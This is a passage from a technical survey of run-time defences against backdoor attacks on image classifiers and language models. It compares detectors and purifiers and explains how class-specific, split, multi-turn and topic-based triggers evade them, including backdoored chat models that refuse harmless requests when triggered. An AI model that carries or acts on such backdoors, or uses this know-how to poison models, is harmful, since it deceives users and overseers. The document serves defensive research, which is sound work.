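*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and colleagues, 2018) tests whether the image region behind a network's answer has the same effect on other images. It computes a GradCAM heatmap, as *Februus* does, and keeps everything above 15% of the maximum. It also runs the network on separate segments of the image to find other possible classes, then makes extra masks that leave out the regions supporting those classes. On a stop sign with a trigger sticker, this should separate the sticker from the word STOP.

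SentiNet then pastes the masked region onto clean test images and counts how many the network gives the attacker's label. A large region could change the label by covering the object, so SentiNet repeats the test with random noise in place of the region's contents. If the original region changes many labels but the network stays confident with the noise, the region probably contains a trigger.

SentiNet's low heatmap threshold should help it find scattered pieces. In the earlier example of four quarters with unequal heat, *Februus* found only two, but SentiNet's mask would include all four. However, an incomplete trigger is hard to detect by pasting, because a quarter that barely changes the answer for one stop sign also has to change it for many unrelated images. If the backdoor requires every piece, the mask must contain them all, or the pasted region has no effect and SentiNet misses the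 attack.

Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet on images containing two adversarial patches. It caught 368 of 369 successful attacks, and its masks covered substantial parts of both patches 97.4% of the time. However, each patch could fool a network without a backdoor on its own, so the experiment does not show that SentiNet can detect two halves of a backdoor trigger.

The researchers found that partly transparent patches covering more than about 35% of the image fell below the detection boundary but still succeeded 90% of the time. Few stickers cover that much of a road sign. A weakened trigger can therefore escape detection and still work, but the result doesn't show that a small fragment can.

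SentiNet also performed worse on the road-sign backdoor of Gu and colleagues than on the other attacks, probably because the road-sign network produces coarser heatmaps. It caught 85% of the successful attacks and rejected 13.1% of clean stop signs.

### Brightening and corrupting the image

The detector of Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, multiplies every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 in turn, and cuts off anything above the maximum. Its score is the share of these brightened copies that keep the original label:

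SPC(x) = (number of multipliers n for which C(n·x) = C(x)) / (number of multipliers),

where C(x) is the network's label for image x. A clean image soon turns into glare and its label changes, but a strong trigger tends to hold the label, so SCALE-UP rejects images with high scores.

The effect of brightening on a fragment should depend on the fragment's colour. If red, green and blue each range from 0 to 1, pure yellow is (1, 1, 0), and brightening leaves it unchanged. A stop-sign red of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) becomes (1, 0.3, 0.3) when multiplied by 3 and white when multiplied by 11. A dull grey fragment would fade with the sign, but a yellow corner would stay intact, so SCALE-UP might catch a fragment that STRIP would miss.

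Guo and colleagues also tested a weakly learned trigger by poisoning only 0.4% of the CIFAR-10 training images. The complete trigger then worked less than 70% of the time. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random attack image receives a more suspicious score than a random clean one (0.5 is no better than chance). The AUROC was above 0.95 for attack images that fooled the network, but only above 0.8 for all images with the trigger. The attack had therefore failed on many of the images that were hard to detect. An AUROC does not give the miss rate at the threshold a defender would use.

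In independent tests, SCALE-UP often failed on complete triggers. Abad and colleagues ran it with its default settings on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and averaged the results over several attacks and networks. The attack success rate after filtering ranged from 48.6% when they poisoned 0.5% of the training data to 84.3% when they poisoned 20%. An attacker has little reason to remove any of the trigger when the detector performs this badly.

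*Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents TeCo, which applies 15 common corruptions to an image, each at five levels of severity. For each corruption, TeCo records the lowest level that changes the network's label, or 6 if none does. The score is the standard deviation of these 15 numbers. Clean images tend to give similar numbers for most corruptions, whereas a trigger may withstand one corruption at full strength and fail at the first level of another.

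An incomplete trigger could pass TeCo if every corruption disabled it easily. With four corruptions instead of 15, a complete trigger might give the levels 6, 6, 1 and 2, with a standard deviation of about 2.3. A weak fragment might give 1, 2, 1 and 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.4. If the threshold is 1, TeCo rejects the complete trigger and accepts the fragment. But if the fragment resists brightening as well as the complete trigger does and is more vulnerable only to blur, its levels could be more uneven, and TeCo would detect it more easily.

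For complete triggers, TeCo's average AUROC was 0.943 across seven attacks and several datasets and networks. With the same threshold in every case, it correctly classified about 79% of inputs as clean or attacked.

Liu et al. and Guo et al. also tested STRIP against the basic patch attack on CIFAR-10. Liu et al. reported an AUROC of 0.790 with a trigger that worked 95.0% of the time, while Guo et al. reported 0.989 with a trigger that worked at least 98% of the time. The weaker backdoor was harder to detect, as expected, but the two studies also used different networks and training settings.

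### Looking for unusual internal features

*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) describes a detector, Beatrix, that does not disturb the input. It examines the feature maps inside the network and calculates how strongly each pair of filters responds at the same places. If v_ik is the response of filter i at position k, the value for filters i and j is

G_ij = Σ_k v_ik · v_jk.

These values form a Gram matrix. Beatrix also computes versions with higher powers, which give more weight to strong responses. It compares each value with the normal range for clean images of the class the network predicted. The range extends ten median absolute deviations on either side of the median, where one deviation is the typical distance of a value from the median. Beatrix averages how far the values fall outside their ranges and rejects the image if the average is higher than for, say, 95% of clean images.

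Each value Beatrix checks is a sum over positions, so a plain patch a quarter of the size contributes roughly a quarter as much, and some values could fall back into the normal range. But if the fragment makes the network label a stop sign "speed limit", Beatrix compares the image with clean speed-limit signs, and the octagon and the word STOP may look abnormal regardless of how much of the trigger is present. Beatrix also does not test whether the fragment withstands a disturbance, so being fragile does not help the fragment escape detection. In theory, this gives Beatrix an advantage against fragments that cause the wrong label, provided the chosen layer preserves the difference between the two signs. Beatrix also needs access to the network's internal features and clean images from each class.

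Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy compared the detector FLARE with TRIM. FLARE performed fairly well against split triggers, but they tested it only with all the pieces present, so their tests don't measure how it would perform if the attacker left some out.

### Rejecting an image or repairing it

When a detector rejects an image, the car gets no reading, even if the rejection is a false alarm. If a car passes 10,000 clean signs, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate withholds about 100 readings. A purifier that lowers accuracy by one percentage point causes about 100 more wrong readings on the same signs, without warning. Missing readings are safer than wrong ones if the car can slow down, use a map or wait for the next image, but more dangerous if it has to act at once.

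Combining a detector's results across video frames can partly solve this problem. Chou and colleagues filmed a banana with and without a printed adversarial patch. SentiNet detected the patch in 93.7% of the attacked frames and accepted 90.2% of the clean ones. A majority vote over ten frames gave the right result throughout both kinds of video. Voting works when the detector's mistakes vary from frame to frame, but a torn sticker is torn in every frame, so a detector that misses it once may keep missing it.

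A run-time detector also needs to be fast. SentiNet takes about 2.5 seconds per image, which Chou and colleagues acknowledge could make it impractical for driving. STRIP with ten copies added 6.1 milliseconds to the 4.6 milliseconds a road-sign network took to make a prediction. Guo and colleagues report that SCALE-UP made classification only about 5% slower when the network processed all the copies together. TeCo may need 75 additional predictions per image.

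A fragment that a detector misses also reaches the network whole, whereas a purifier might still weaken it.

### Combining the two

Abbasi and colleagues recommend layered defences, and a detector combined with a purifier is an obvious example. The benefit depends on how the defender connects them. Suppose an attack always works without a defence, the detector misses 5% of attacks, the purifier fails on 5%, and their failures are independent. There are three simple arrangements:

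- If the system purifies only the images that the detector flags, 9.75% of attacks succeed: the 5% that the detector misses, plus 5% of the remaining 95%.
- If the system purifies every image and always gives an answer, 5% succeed, and the detector's alarm serves only as a warning.
- If the system purifies every image but refuses to answer when the detector flags the original, only 0.25% succeed (0.05 × 0.05).

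Purifying only flagged images protects clean ones from damage but stops fewer attacks than purifying everything. The large improvement requires a system that can withhold a prediction and two defences that fail on different images. SentiNet and *Februus* both rely on GradCAM, so both might miss a fragment with a weak heatmap signal. STRIP or Beatrix would probably complement *Februus* better. The detector should also examine the original image, because the purified one may contain a residual trigger that is harder to detect.

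Chou and colleagues suggest covering the region that SentiNet identifies and returning the network's new answer. This would turn the detector into a purifier, but they do not measure how often the new answer is correct. DataElixir already flags and purifies inputs, but Yu and colleagues tested it only on complete triggers, so their results don't show whether it would flag a sign with only part of a patch.

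## Can run-time defences stop a trigger that works only on certain classes?

An attacker who wants a car to drive past stop signs has no use for a sticker that also works on warning signs. A class-specific Trojan, the older meaning of "partial", spares the other signs, which also undermines defences that expect a trigger to work on any image. If K is the set of source classes, on which the trigger is meant to work, and y is the correct label of image x, the attacker wants

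f(T(x)) = t when y is in K, and f(T(x)) = y otherwise.

The attack therefore has two success rates, which should be high for the source classes and low for all other classes.

### Tying the trigger to the source class

Poisoning only stop signs does not produce a trigger that works only on stop signs. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) added a small box pattern to 200 images of German road signs from a single class, about 0.5% of the training images, and gave them the target label. The trigger then worked on 99.6% of images from that class, but also on 54.6% of images across all classes. When they poisoned ten classes, the rate across all classes rose to 95.8%. Even with one poisoned class, the trigger worked on 98.7% of pictures that belonged to none of the classes. The network had learned to treat the box as sufficient evidence for the target label, whatever else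 was in the picture. Gu and colleagues' stop-sign network may well have learned the same rule.

Tang and colleagues' targeted contamination attack (TaCT) confines the trigger to a source class by adding "cover images" to the training data. These images come from other classes and carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. When attack images made up 2% of the training data and cover images 0.1%, the trigger worked on 97.0% of images from the source class and 12.1% of images from other classes. With 1% cover images, the rates were 98.0% and 4.7%. An attacker can carry out TaCT while controlling only a small part of the training data.

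Cover images work like the examples that contain only one piece of a two-piece trigger, which teach a network to require both pieces. Here the second piece is the source class itself. The network learns to output "speed limit" when it detects both the yellow square and the features of a stop sign, such as the octagon and the word STOP. The attacker doesn't have to add the second piece, because every stop sign already has it.

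This also makes attack images harder to tell apart from genuine target-class images inside the network. Tang and colleagues plotted the internal features of both kinds of image along the features' two main directions of variation. The two groups mingled under TaCT, whereas they stay separate under an ordinary backdoor.

### Tests that move or dilute the trigger

SentiNet cuts out a suspicious region and pastes it onto other images. Suppose its test images are spread evenly over 43 kinds of road sign, and the trigger works on 98% of images from one source class and 4.7% of images from other classes. The pasted trigger would change the answer on only about 7% of the test images, whereas an ordinary trigger would change it on nearly all of them. At that rate, most clean regions would look at least as suspicious as the trigger.

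Tang and colleagues gave SentiNet the exact position of the trigger, which made the test easier. Even so, it had to reject 82.6% of clean road signs to catch 95% of the attack images. With an ordinary backdoor, it rejected 0.08% of clean signs.

STRIP blends the incoming image with others, which weakens its source-class features and mixes them with features of other classes. Doan and colleagues state that STRIP cannot deal with class-specific Trojans. STRIP's developers were also doubtful after testing it against such a Trojan on CIFAR-10, with seven of the ten classes as sources. The entropies of clean and attacking images differed, but the developers concluded that a defender would need examples of attacking images to use the difference.

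Measurements by Tang and colleagues support the claim, although how badly STRIP fails depends on the dataset. To catch 95% of attack images, STRIP had to reject 75.4% of clean road signs but only 21.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images. They attribute the gap to the road-sign dataset having 43 classes instead of ten. With more classes, fewer of the images randomly chosen for blending come from the source class, so fewer blended copies keep the source-class features that the trigger needs.

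Tang and colleagues checked this by blending only with images from the source class, and the false-alarm rates fell to 54.2% and 11.3%, so the mismatch between classes explains part of the failure. They attribute the rest to the blending itself, which destroys some source-class features even when both images show the same kind of sign. A real defender could not use this version without knowing the source class.

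The table gives the false-alarm rates from the comparison, with each defence set to catch 95% of attacks. In the first four rows, a false alarm is a clean image that the defence rejects. The defences in the last three rows inspect a model or its training data, and a false alarm there is an uninfected class that the defence flags. Activation Clustering looks for two separate groups among the internal features of each class.

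| Defence | Road signs, ordinary trigger | Road signs, class-specific | CIFAR-10, ordinary trigger | CIFAR-10, class-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 1.82% | 75.4% | 0% | 21.6% |
| STRIP, blending with the source class only | Not given | 54.2% | Not given | 11.3% |
| SentiNet | 0.08% | 82.6% | 0% | 85.9% |
| SCAn, run-time version | 0.20% | 0.32% | 0.19% | 0.47% |
| SCAn, training-data version | 0% | 0.15% | 0% | 0% |
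| *Neural Cleanse* | 9.4% | 95.3% | 5.36% | 92.5% |
| Activation Clustering | 0% | 77.5% | 0% | 21.1% |

At its usual threshold, *Neural Cleanse* flagged the true target label in only 89 of 1,376 backdoored road-sign networks. Wang and colleagues propose searching each pair of classes separately, which would require 1,806 searches for a network with 43 kinds of sign, up from 43 searches. They report that this worked on a handwritten-digit network with one infected pair, but give no figures.

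### What happened when *Februus* met a class-specific Trojan

Purification should have an advantage here. *Februus* tries to remove the trigger from the input rather than move it to another image, so it doesn't matter whether the trigger would work on another image. If the purifier removes the yellow square, the square cannot affect a stop sign or any other sign.

Doan and colleagues tested a trigger that works only on certain classes in a face-recognition network that distinguishes 170 people. They chose 50 people at random as the source classes, any of whom could impersonate the target person by showing the trigger. The attack succeeded on 97.95% of their images without a defence and on 15.24% after one pass through *Februus*. The paper's three other complex attacks on the same task, which used several triggers or a trigger in pieces, had success rates of 0.32% or less after purification.

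The network also recognised only 83.61% of purified faces that had carried the trigger, compared with 91.3% to 91.8% in the other three tests. Accuracy on clean faces fell much less, from 90.72% to 89.60%. Doan and colleagues write that they could reduce the attack's success further, but only by giving up accuracy.

The 83.61% accuracy and 15.24% attack success rate probably describe different sets of images. If they described the same set, only 1.15% of faces would have received some other wrong label, yet the network misidentified about 9% of clean faces even before purification. The accuracy may cover all 170 people and the attack success rate only the 50 sources.

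The trigger also worked up to 17.7% of the time on people outside the chosen 50, so the backdoor was not perfectly class-specific. Doan and colleagues describe poisoning the 50 source classes but do not mention cover images, which are correctly labelled images with the trigger. Tang and colleagues' road-sign results suggest that without cover images, a trigger trained on 50 classes would have worked on almost everyone. The much lower rate therefore hints that the training data included some cover images, though the two experiments used different networks and images.

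The class-specific Trojan tested in *Februus* was also broad, with 50 source classes out of 170. If the trigger were pasted onto faces spread evenly over all 170 people, it would still change the answer on at least 29% of the faces. TaCT has only one source class, so the *Februus* result may not carry over to it.

### Why purification did worse

*Februus* probably left enough of the trigger in many of these images to set off the backdoor. Damaged images alone are unlikely to explain the 15.24%, because a random guess among 170 people would name the target only about 0.6% of the time.

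The heatmap is a plausible cause, although Doan and colleagues did not test this. An ordinary trigger dominates the heatmap, but a class-specific one works only together with the features of the source class. As a simplified example, let u be the strength of the trigger's features and v the strength of the source person's, and suppose the target's score is their product:

y_t = u · v, so ∂y_t/∂u = v and ∂y_t/∂v = u.

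The target class's score rises with both the trigger and the facial features, so GradCAM highlights both. If the eyes score higher than the trigger on the heatmap, the trigger may fall below the 0.7 cut-off that *Februus* used for faces, and the system repaints the eyes instead. The attack still works unless the repainting removes the facial features it needs. In that case the attack fails, but the network may no longer recognise the person. This would explain both the higher attack success rate and the lower accuracy.

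*LOTUS* (2024), a newer attack by Cheng, Tao and colleagues, offers some indirect support. It divides the source class into hidden groups and gives each group its own trigger. In the paper's GradCAM heatmaps of backdoored networks, the hottest regions were at the trigger for two earlier attacks, but for *LOTUS* they looked more like those of a clean network. Cheng and colleagues did not run *Februus* on these images, and their attack ties the trigger to the image more tightly than the face-recognition Trojan did.

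Because the researchers know where they put the trigger, they could test the explanation by removing exactly that region, repairing it in the usual way and measuring how often the network still predicts the target class. A rate near zero would mean that *Februus* has trouble finding the trigger, while a rate near 15% would point to the repair or to the network's response to the repaired face.

If the heatmap is the problem, purifiers that don't use one may avoid it. Blurring affects a yellow square in the same way whether the trigger works on one class or all of them, and any damage to the stop sign's own features could weaken the backdoor further. TRIM, which paints over one segment at a time, should also find the trigger, because removing it changes the answer back to "stop". But removing the word STOP might also change the answer, because the backdoor also depends on the sign's features.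 TRIM would then flag both regions and repaint part of the sign along with the yellow square. These predictions are based on how the methods work and need to be tested with class-specific triggers.

### Looking for two groups in one class

Tang and colleagues designed a defence, SCAn (statistical contamination analyzer), to detect a trace that TaCT still leaves. After poisoning, the class "speed limit" contains both genuine speed-limit signs and altered stop signs. Even if the two groups overlap, two centres should describe the class better than one.

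Let r be the list of numbers that represents an image in the network's second-to-last layer. SCAn treats it as a sum,

r = μ + ε,

where μ is the centre of the image's class and ε is variation from causes such as lighting and camera angle. It assumes that this variation follows the same distribution in every class, so it can estimate the distribution from clean images of all classes together. For each class, it then splits the images into two groups and calculates

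J = Σ_r [(r − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (r − μ) − (r − μ_j)ᵀ S⁻¹ (r − μ_j)].

μ is the single centre, μ_j is the centre of the group that contains r, and S is the covariance matrix of ε, which describes how much images normally vary in each direction. The first term measures how far an image lies from the single centre, and the second measures how far it lies from its group's centre. Multiplying by S⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which all classes vary widely, such as brightness, so a difference between the groups can stand out even when ordinary clustering misses it. SCAn flags any class whose J is much higher than that of the other classes.

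Using 1,000 clean images for comparison, the training-data version caught 95% of infected classes, with a false-alarm rate of 0.15% on road signs and zero on CIFAR-10. But it needs the training set, which the buyer of a finished network usually doesn't have.

The run-time version adds each incoming image to the collection for its predicted class and repeats the analysis. It rejects the image if the class now looks mixed and the image falls in the suspicious group. Its false-alarm rates on class-specific triggers stayed below 0.5%, far lower than those of STRIP or SentiNet. However, Tang and colleagues estimate that the detector needs about 50 attack images before it becomes reliable, so a car could misread dozens of stop signs first.

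*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* criticises SCAn for this delay and for assuming that features follow a normal distribution. In the paper's statistical test, about 60% of features did not follow one. Beatrix checks each image separately and doesn't need the trigger to work on other images, so tying the trigger to stop signs should not by itself hide it.

The most detailed support comes from the input-aware attack, which is even more restrictive because each trigger is meant to work on only one image. When an image carried another image's trigger, the backdoored networks still classified it correctly more than 80% of the time. Using 30 clean images per class, Beatrix achieved an F1 score of 91.1% against this attack, compared with 36.9% for the best earlier defence. (F1 combines the share of attacks that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.) These results make Beatrix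 promising for detecting class-specific triggers, but a trigger that changes with every image may leave different traces from a fixed yellow square that works only on stop signs.

### Triggers for part of a class

A defender who suspects a class-specific Trojan can test one source class at a time, but *LOTUS* makes that harder too. Cheng and colleagues assume that the attacker supplies the finished network. In the stop-sign case, the attacker might sort stop signs into four groups by features that people would not notice, and give each group a different coloured patch that works only on that group.

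Poisoning each group with its own patch was not enough, because every patch worked on every group about 98% of the time. Adding correctly labelled images with a wrong patch reduced the success of single wrong patches to 19.0%, but combinations of patches still worked 73.9% of the time. Cheng and colleagues therefore also trained the network to give the correct label when an image carried both the right patch and a wrong one. Single wrong patches then worked 14.2% of the time and combinations 0.02%, while the right patch alone worked on 91.4% of images.

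Such a network is easier to fool with one patch than with two, the opposite of what happens with an any-piece trigger. A purifier could even switch the backdoor on, by removing only the wrong patch from an image that carried both the right patch and a wrong one.

STRIP did not separate *LOTUS* images from clean ones. In *LOTUS*, the entropies of 400 clean and 400 attacking images overlapped heavily, both on CIFAR-10 and on larger photographs. This happens because blending disturbs the features that place an image in the right group, an explanation similar to the one for TaCT.

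When Cheng and colleagues gave *Neural Cleanse* 100 clean images from the source class, it detected an ordinary patch limited to that class but missed *LOTUS*. It flagged three of the four groups when they also told it the true groups. When the defender had to guess the groups with a standard clustering method, the best match between a guessed group and a true one was 67%, and *Neural Cleanse* found nothing suspicious.

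Model repair also works poorly against triggers that depend on the image's own features. After each of six repair methods, *LOTUS* still worked on 31.3% to 46.9% of images. Cheng and colleagues also tried four of those methods on an ordinary patch, and each cut its success rate to below 2%. Two other methods lowered TaCT's success rate only slightly, from 76% to 74% and from 98% to 92%. A defender who cannot repair the network has more reason to purify its inputs, but needs a purifier that can find a trigger even when it doesn't dominate the heatmap.

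## Can purification protect language models from incomplete or scattered triggers?

Text purifiers delete suspicious words from a prompt, reword the whole prompt, or add harmless text to draw the model's attention away from the trigger. (Papers on language models often use "purification" in another sense. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) applies it to methods that weaken the link between trigger and output inside the model, which is model repair.)

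### Deleting, rewording and diluting

A nonsense word such as "cf" makes the sentence around it improbable, and the word filter ONION exploits this. A small language model, usually GPT-2 from 2019, computes the perplexity of the sentence, a number that is high when the words are hard to predict. ONION then deletes each word in turn and measures the perplexity again. *MSDT* (2022) gives the suspicion score of word i as

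f_i = p_0 − p_i,

where p_0 is the perplexity of the full sentence and p_i the perplexity without word i.

In an invented example, the sentence "The film cf was a quiet delight" has a perplexity of 400, which falls to 90 without "cf" and rises to 430 without "quiet". The scores are 310 for "cf" and −30 for "quiet". With a threshold of 50, ONION deletes "cf" and passes "The film was a quiet delight" to the model. The defender chooses the threshold using clean text, as *RAP* (2021) explains. A lower threshold catches more triggers but also deletes more ordinary words.

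Back-translation translates the prompt into another language and back, which should preserve the meaning but change many of the exact words. This could remove an unusual adverb, but a translator normally leaves a name like "James Bond" unchanged.

*Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) adds text instead of removing it. The system looks up a prompt's keywords in the dictionary database WordNet and adds their definitions to the prompt. The trigger stays in the prompt, but the added text is meant to reduce its influence.

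The older methods are still in use, mainly as baselines. *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) describes ONION as a way to find triggers in program code, and *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) compares its defence with ONION running on GPT-2. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, October 2026) tests ONION, back-translation and RAP, a run-time detector that perturbs a prompt and checks how robust the model's output is.

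### Deleting one word of several

The image purifier TRIM can miss two trigger pieces when either one is enough to activate the backdoor, because removing one leaves the model's answer unchanged. ONION avoids this problem because it measures how each word affects the sentence's fluency and doesn't use the backdoored model's answer. In "The film cf was a quiet bb delight", deleting either nonsense word lowers the perplexity. Leaving out "bb" wouldn't make "cf" any harder to find.

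Triggers that are ordinary phrases are harder for ONION to detect. Once a sentence contains "James", the word "Bond" is easy to predict, so deleting it may barely lower the perplexity. ONION tests one word at a time, so it never measures the perplexity of the sentence without the whole name.

If ONION deletes each of two trigger words with probability d, independently, the attack gets through with probability

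- (1 − d)² when the model needs both words, and
- 1 − d² when either word is enough.

With d = 0.5, these are 25% and 75%. An attacker with several words that are each sufficient can also use a different one each time. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) notes that spreading several trigger words across prompts makes screening harder.

The two-word attack by Huang and colleagues, which puts one common word in the instruction and another in the input, shows how small d can be. ONION deleted none of the trigger words in the instructions and 12.1% of those in the inputs. Huang and colleagues do not report how often the attack still worked afterwards. Because the model needs both words, deleting trigger words could have stopped at most about 12% of the attacks. It would have stopped none if either word had been enough, because ONION never deleted the one in the instruction.

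Huang and colleagues attribute this to the small effect of common words on perplexity, but their own measurements are less clear. On a set of emotional messages, adding one trigger word to the end of the instruction raised its perplexity by 505, which is not a small effect, and adding both words raised it by 1,601. Splitting the trigger therefore makes each part of the prompt less suspicious than if it contained both words, but still noticeable. In the ONION test, the words were near the start of each part, where they may have disturbed the sentence less.

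They also tried IMBERT, a filter that uses the backdoored model's attention scores to choose which words to remove, but the attack still worked more than 95% of the time. They suggest that in a model trained to predict the next word, the link between input words and the answer is less obvious than in an ordinary text classifier.

### Triggers spread over a conversation

A chat model processes the earlier conversation along with each new message, so an attacker can put one piece of the trigger in the first message and another in the second. In *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained two chat models to refuse a harmless request when both pieces had appeared and to answer normally when only one had. The pieces were rare words ("bb" and "cf"), names at the start of messages ("John:" and "Jeff:"), or strings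 optimised by a search algorithm.

The table gives attack success rates with 10% of the training data poisoned. BKI is a filter that removes the words that most influence the model's last internal layer. Contrastive decoding, the defence Tong and colleagues propose, changes how the model chooses its output.

| Model and trigger | No defence | ONION | BKI | Contrastive decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
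| Mistral, rare words | 96.4% | 1.4% | 96.4% | 10.3% |
| Mistral, names | 95.7% | 55.2% | 97.8% | 18.3% |
| Mistral, optimised strings | 99.7% | 1.7% | 99.6% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3, rare words | 89.0% | 25.3% | 95.3% | 10.7% |
| Llama 3, names | 72.2% | 46.1% | 70.0% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3, optimised strings | 85.2% | 26.8% | 84.8% | 11.3% |

ONION removed rare words well but names poorly. Even its moderate success against names in Mistral depends on the attack requiring both names. If ONION deleted each name independently, a deletion rate of only about 24% would reduce the attack's success from 95.7% to 55.2%. If either name alone could trigger the attack, about 94% of attacks would get through at the same deletion rate.

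The backdoor in Llama 3 depended less on both trigger words being present. One of the two rare words alone activated it 59.8% of the time, so deleting the other would often not have stopped it. The model also refused about 14% of conversations that contained no trigger, which accounts for some of the 25.3% that remained after ONION.

BKI failed throughout. Tong and colleagues explain that no single word affects the output much and that only the combination does. This makes sense if BKI examines each message alone. When both messages are present, however, deleting either piece of the trigger should have a large effect because it should switch the backdoor off. A version of BKI that examined the whole conversation might therefore find this kind of trigger, although it would miss one that still works with a piece missing.

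Examining the whole conversation takes time. ONION needs one extra run of GPT-2 for every word, or 1,000 runs for a 1,000-word conversation. Testing every pair of words would need 499,500. Tong and colleagues estimate that cleaning their training data with either filter would take about six times as long as training the model, so they used the filters only at run time.

Checking only the latest messages would take less work but would be unsafe. In Mistral, with 5% of the data poisoned, the names activated the backdoor 98.4% of the time in reverse order and 54.4% of the time when an extra message separated them. Repeating one piece of the trigger can also make up for a missing piece. When the first piece appeared twice and the second was absent, names almost never activated the backdoor, but rare words did so 73.8% of the time with 20% poisoning. The model had apparently learned to rely more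 on the number of rare words than on which ones appeared.

Contrastive decoding doesn't have to find any of the pieces. At each step a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the defender can compute similar probabilities from an earlier layer. The defence scores each token by

log p_final − log p_earlier,

so a token that the earlier layer already favours loses much of its score. The method chooses the earlier layer from the last eight, taking the one whose probabilities differ most from the final ones. The correction fades quickly as the answer continues, because the first few tokens largely determine whether the model refuses.

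This left attack success rates between 0.35% and 31.5% across all 18 combinations of model, trigger and poisoning rate, and made answers slightly worse. But the backdoor always produced the same refusal sentence. An attack with more varied output, such as insecure code, might form too late in the model for the defence to work, or depend less on its opening tokens.

### Triggers with no suspicious words

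Some conversational triggers contain no specific words for a filter to delete. *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models* (2024) uses a combination of topics as the trigger. The backdoor is meant to activate only after all the chosen topics have come up, in the current message or earlier ones. Chen and colleagues give "bank" and "robbery" as an example of such a pair. A user can raise either topic in many different words, so rewording the prompt without changing its meaning would leave the trigger in place. Zhang and colleagues cite attacks from 2026 in which the trigger is the number of the current turn or the length of the text.

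Their own attack puts the trigger in an answer that the model itself gave earlier. The trigger is always a complete, ordinary word, so the experiment tests the effect of its location, not whether fragments of it work. In Llama 2 with 5% poisoning, the attack worked in 93.8% of the conversations where the model had produced the word. ONION lowered this rate to 84.2%, back-translation to 75.8% and RAP to 92.2%. In Mistral and Gemma, ONION made no difference and back-translation lowered the rate by less than four percentage points. The largest reduction in any model was about 21 points, from back-translation on a DeepSeek model.

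Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to the defences' focus on what the user writes. Checking the model's answers as well would fix this, but an ordinary word that fits its context would still have little effect on perplexity.

### What *Lethe* does to the prompt and to the model

*Lethe* reports some of the lowest success rates against scattered text triggers, but it combines two defences, and only one of them acts on the prompt. Besides adding definitions, it trains a clean copy of the original model on a small set of trusted examples, 10% of the training data by default. It then merges the copy's weights with those of the backdoored model. In the simplest form of merging,

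θ_merged = t · θ_clean + (1 − t) · θ_backdoored,

where θ stands for all the weights and t sets the clean model's share. (By default, *Lethe* interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line.) This is model repair, and it requires access to the weights.

Chen and colleagues measured each part separately against the two-word attack of Huang and colleagues. The table gives attack success rates for classifying emotions.

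| Model | No defence | Definitions only | Merging only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 74.9% | 61.9% | 4.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama 2 | 100% | 98.2% | 12.9% | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7 billion parameters) | 100% | 100% | 1.8% | 1.2% |

Almost all the protection comes from merging. The definitions leave both trigger words in the prompt, so a backdoor that requires both can still activate. Replacing the definitions with random tokens was no better, and the attack on Llama 2 then worked every time. Definitions do seem to help once merging has weakened the backdoor. In Llama 2, they reduced the attack's remaining success rate from 12.9% to 3.1%.

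The full system reduced the success rate of attacks that spread topics over several turns from 65% to 9.5% in GPT2-XL, from 38% to 8% in Llama 2 and from 75% to 16% in DeepSeek-R1. The 8% figure for Llama 2 may not be stable, because a separate comparison of merging methods in the same paper gives 17% for the default method. In one conversation the paper describes, the merged model gave advice when asked which car is easiest to steal, but refused once the prompt included definitions of "car" and "steal". The definitions may have made the question's harmful purpose more obvious without affecting the backdoor.

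CleanGen, another defence in the comparison, works entirely at run time, checking each token of the answer against a clean reference model and replacing suspicious ones. With CleanGen in place, attacks using the topic triggers still succeeded 52% of the time in GPT2-XL, 9% in Llama 2 and 11% in DeepSeek-R1, where the rate was lower than with *Lethe*. Like contrastive decoding, CleanGen acts on the answer, so it doesn't depend on how the attacker has divided the trigger. However, it needs a second model that the defender can trust.

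### Prompts that include pictures

When a trigger combines a word with a patch in a picture, cleaning only the picture can work if both parts are needed to activate the backdoor, but it fails if the word alone is enough, as it often was in *BackdoorVLM*.

Huang and colleagues adapted the detector STRIP to a trigger that paired the word "perhaps" in the question with a red patch in the picture. They blended each picture with 100 clean ones, kept the question unchanged, and counted how often the answer stayed the same. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the detector caught fewer than 30% of attacks. This may be because the question itself keeps the answer stable. If it asks about the weather, the model tends to repeat its answer even when a clean picture is blended with others that show no weather.

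*Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026) masks the parts of the picture that matter most to the model. With 45% of the picture masked, the models kept about 89% to 91% of their normal performance on a general test. Masking that much could remove several scattered trigger patches in one pass, as long as each ranks among the most important parts. However, when the backdoor's output was a refusal, very heavy masking slightly increased the attack success rate. Some of those refusals may have been reasonable responses to a mostly masked picture rather than effects of the trigger.

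The defence also replaces the poisoned answers in the training data with the purified ones, so the defender can train a clean model on that data.

### Finding a backdoor from a fragment

A backdoor that still activates when purification has damaged its trigger is also easier to find, because more strings activate it and finding any one of them is enough reason to reject the model.

The scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues relies on this. It first makes the model repeat pieces of its training data by giving it only the marker that normally comes before a user's message. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned examples this way. The scanner collects strings that recur in the output, cuts them into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, and gives each candidate x the score

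L(x) = average over test prompts of [γ·L_attention + δ·L_entropy + ζ·L_divergence],

where γ, δ and ζ are weights. The score is low when the rest of the prompt pays little attention to the candidate, the output becomes unusually predictable, and the model stops giving its normal answer. All three are typical effects of a trigger. The scanner then runs the model with the ten best candidates to see whether its behaviour changes.

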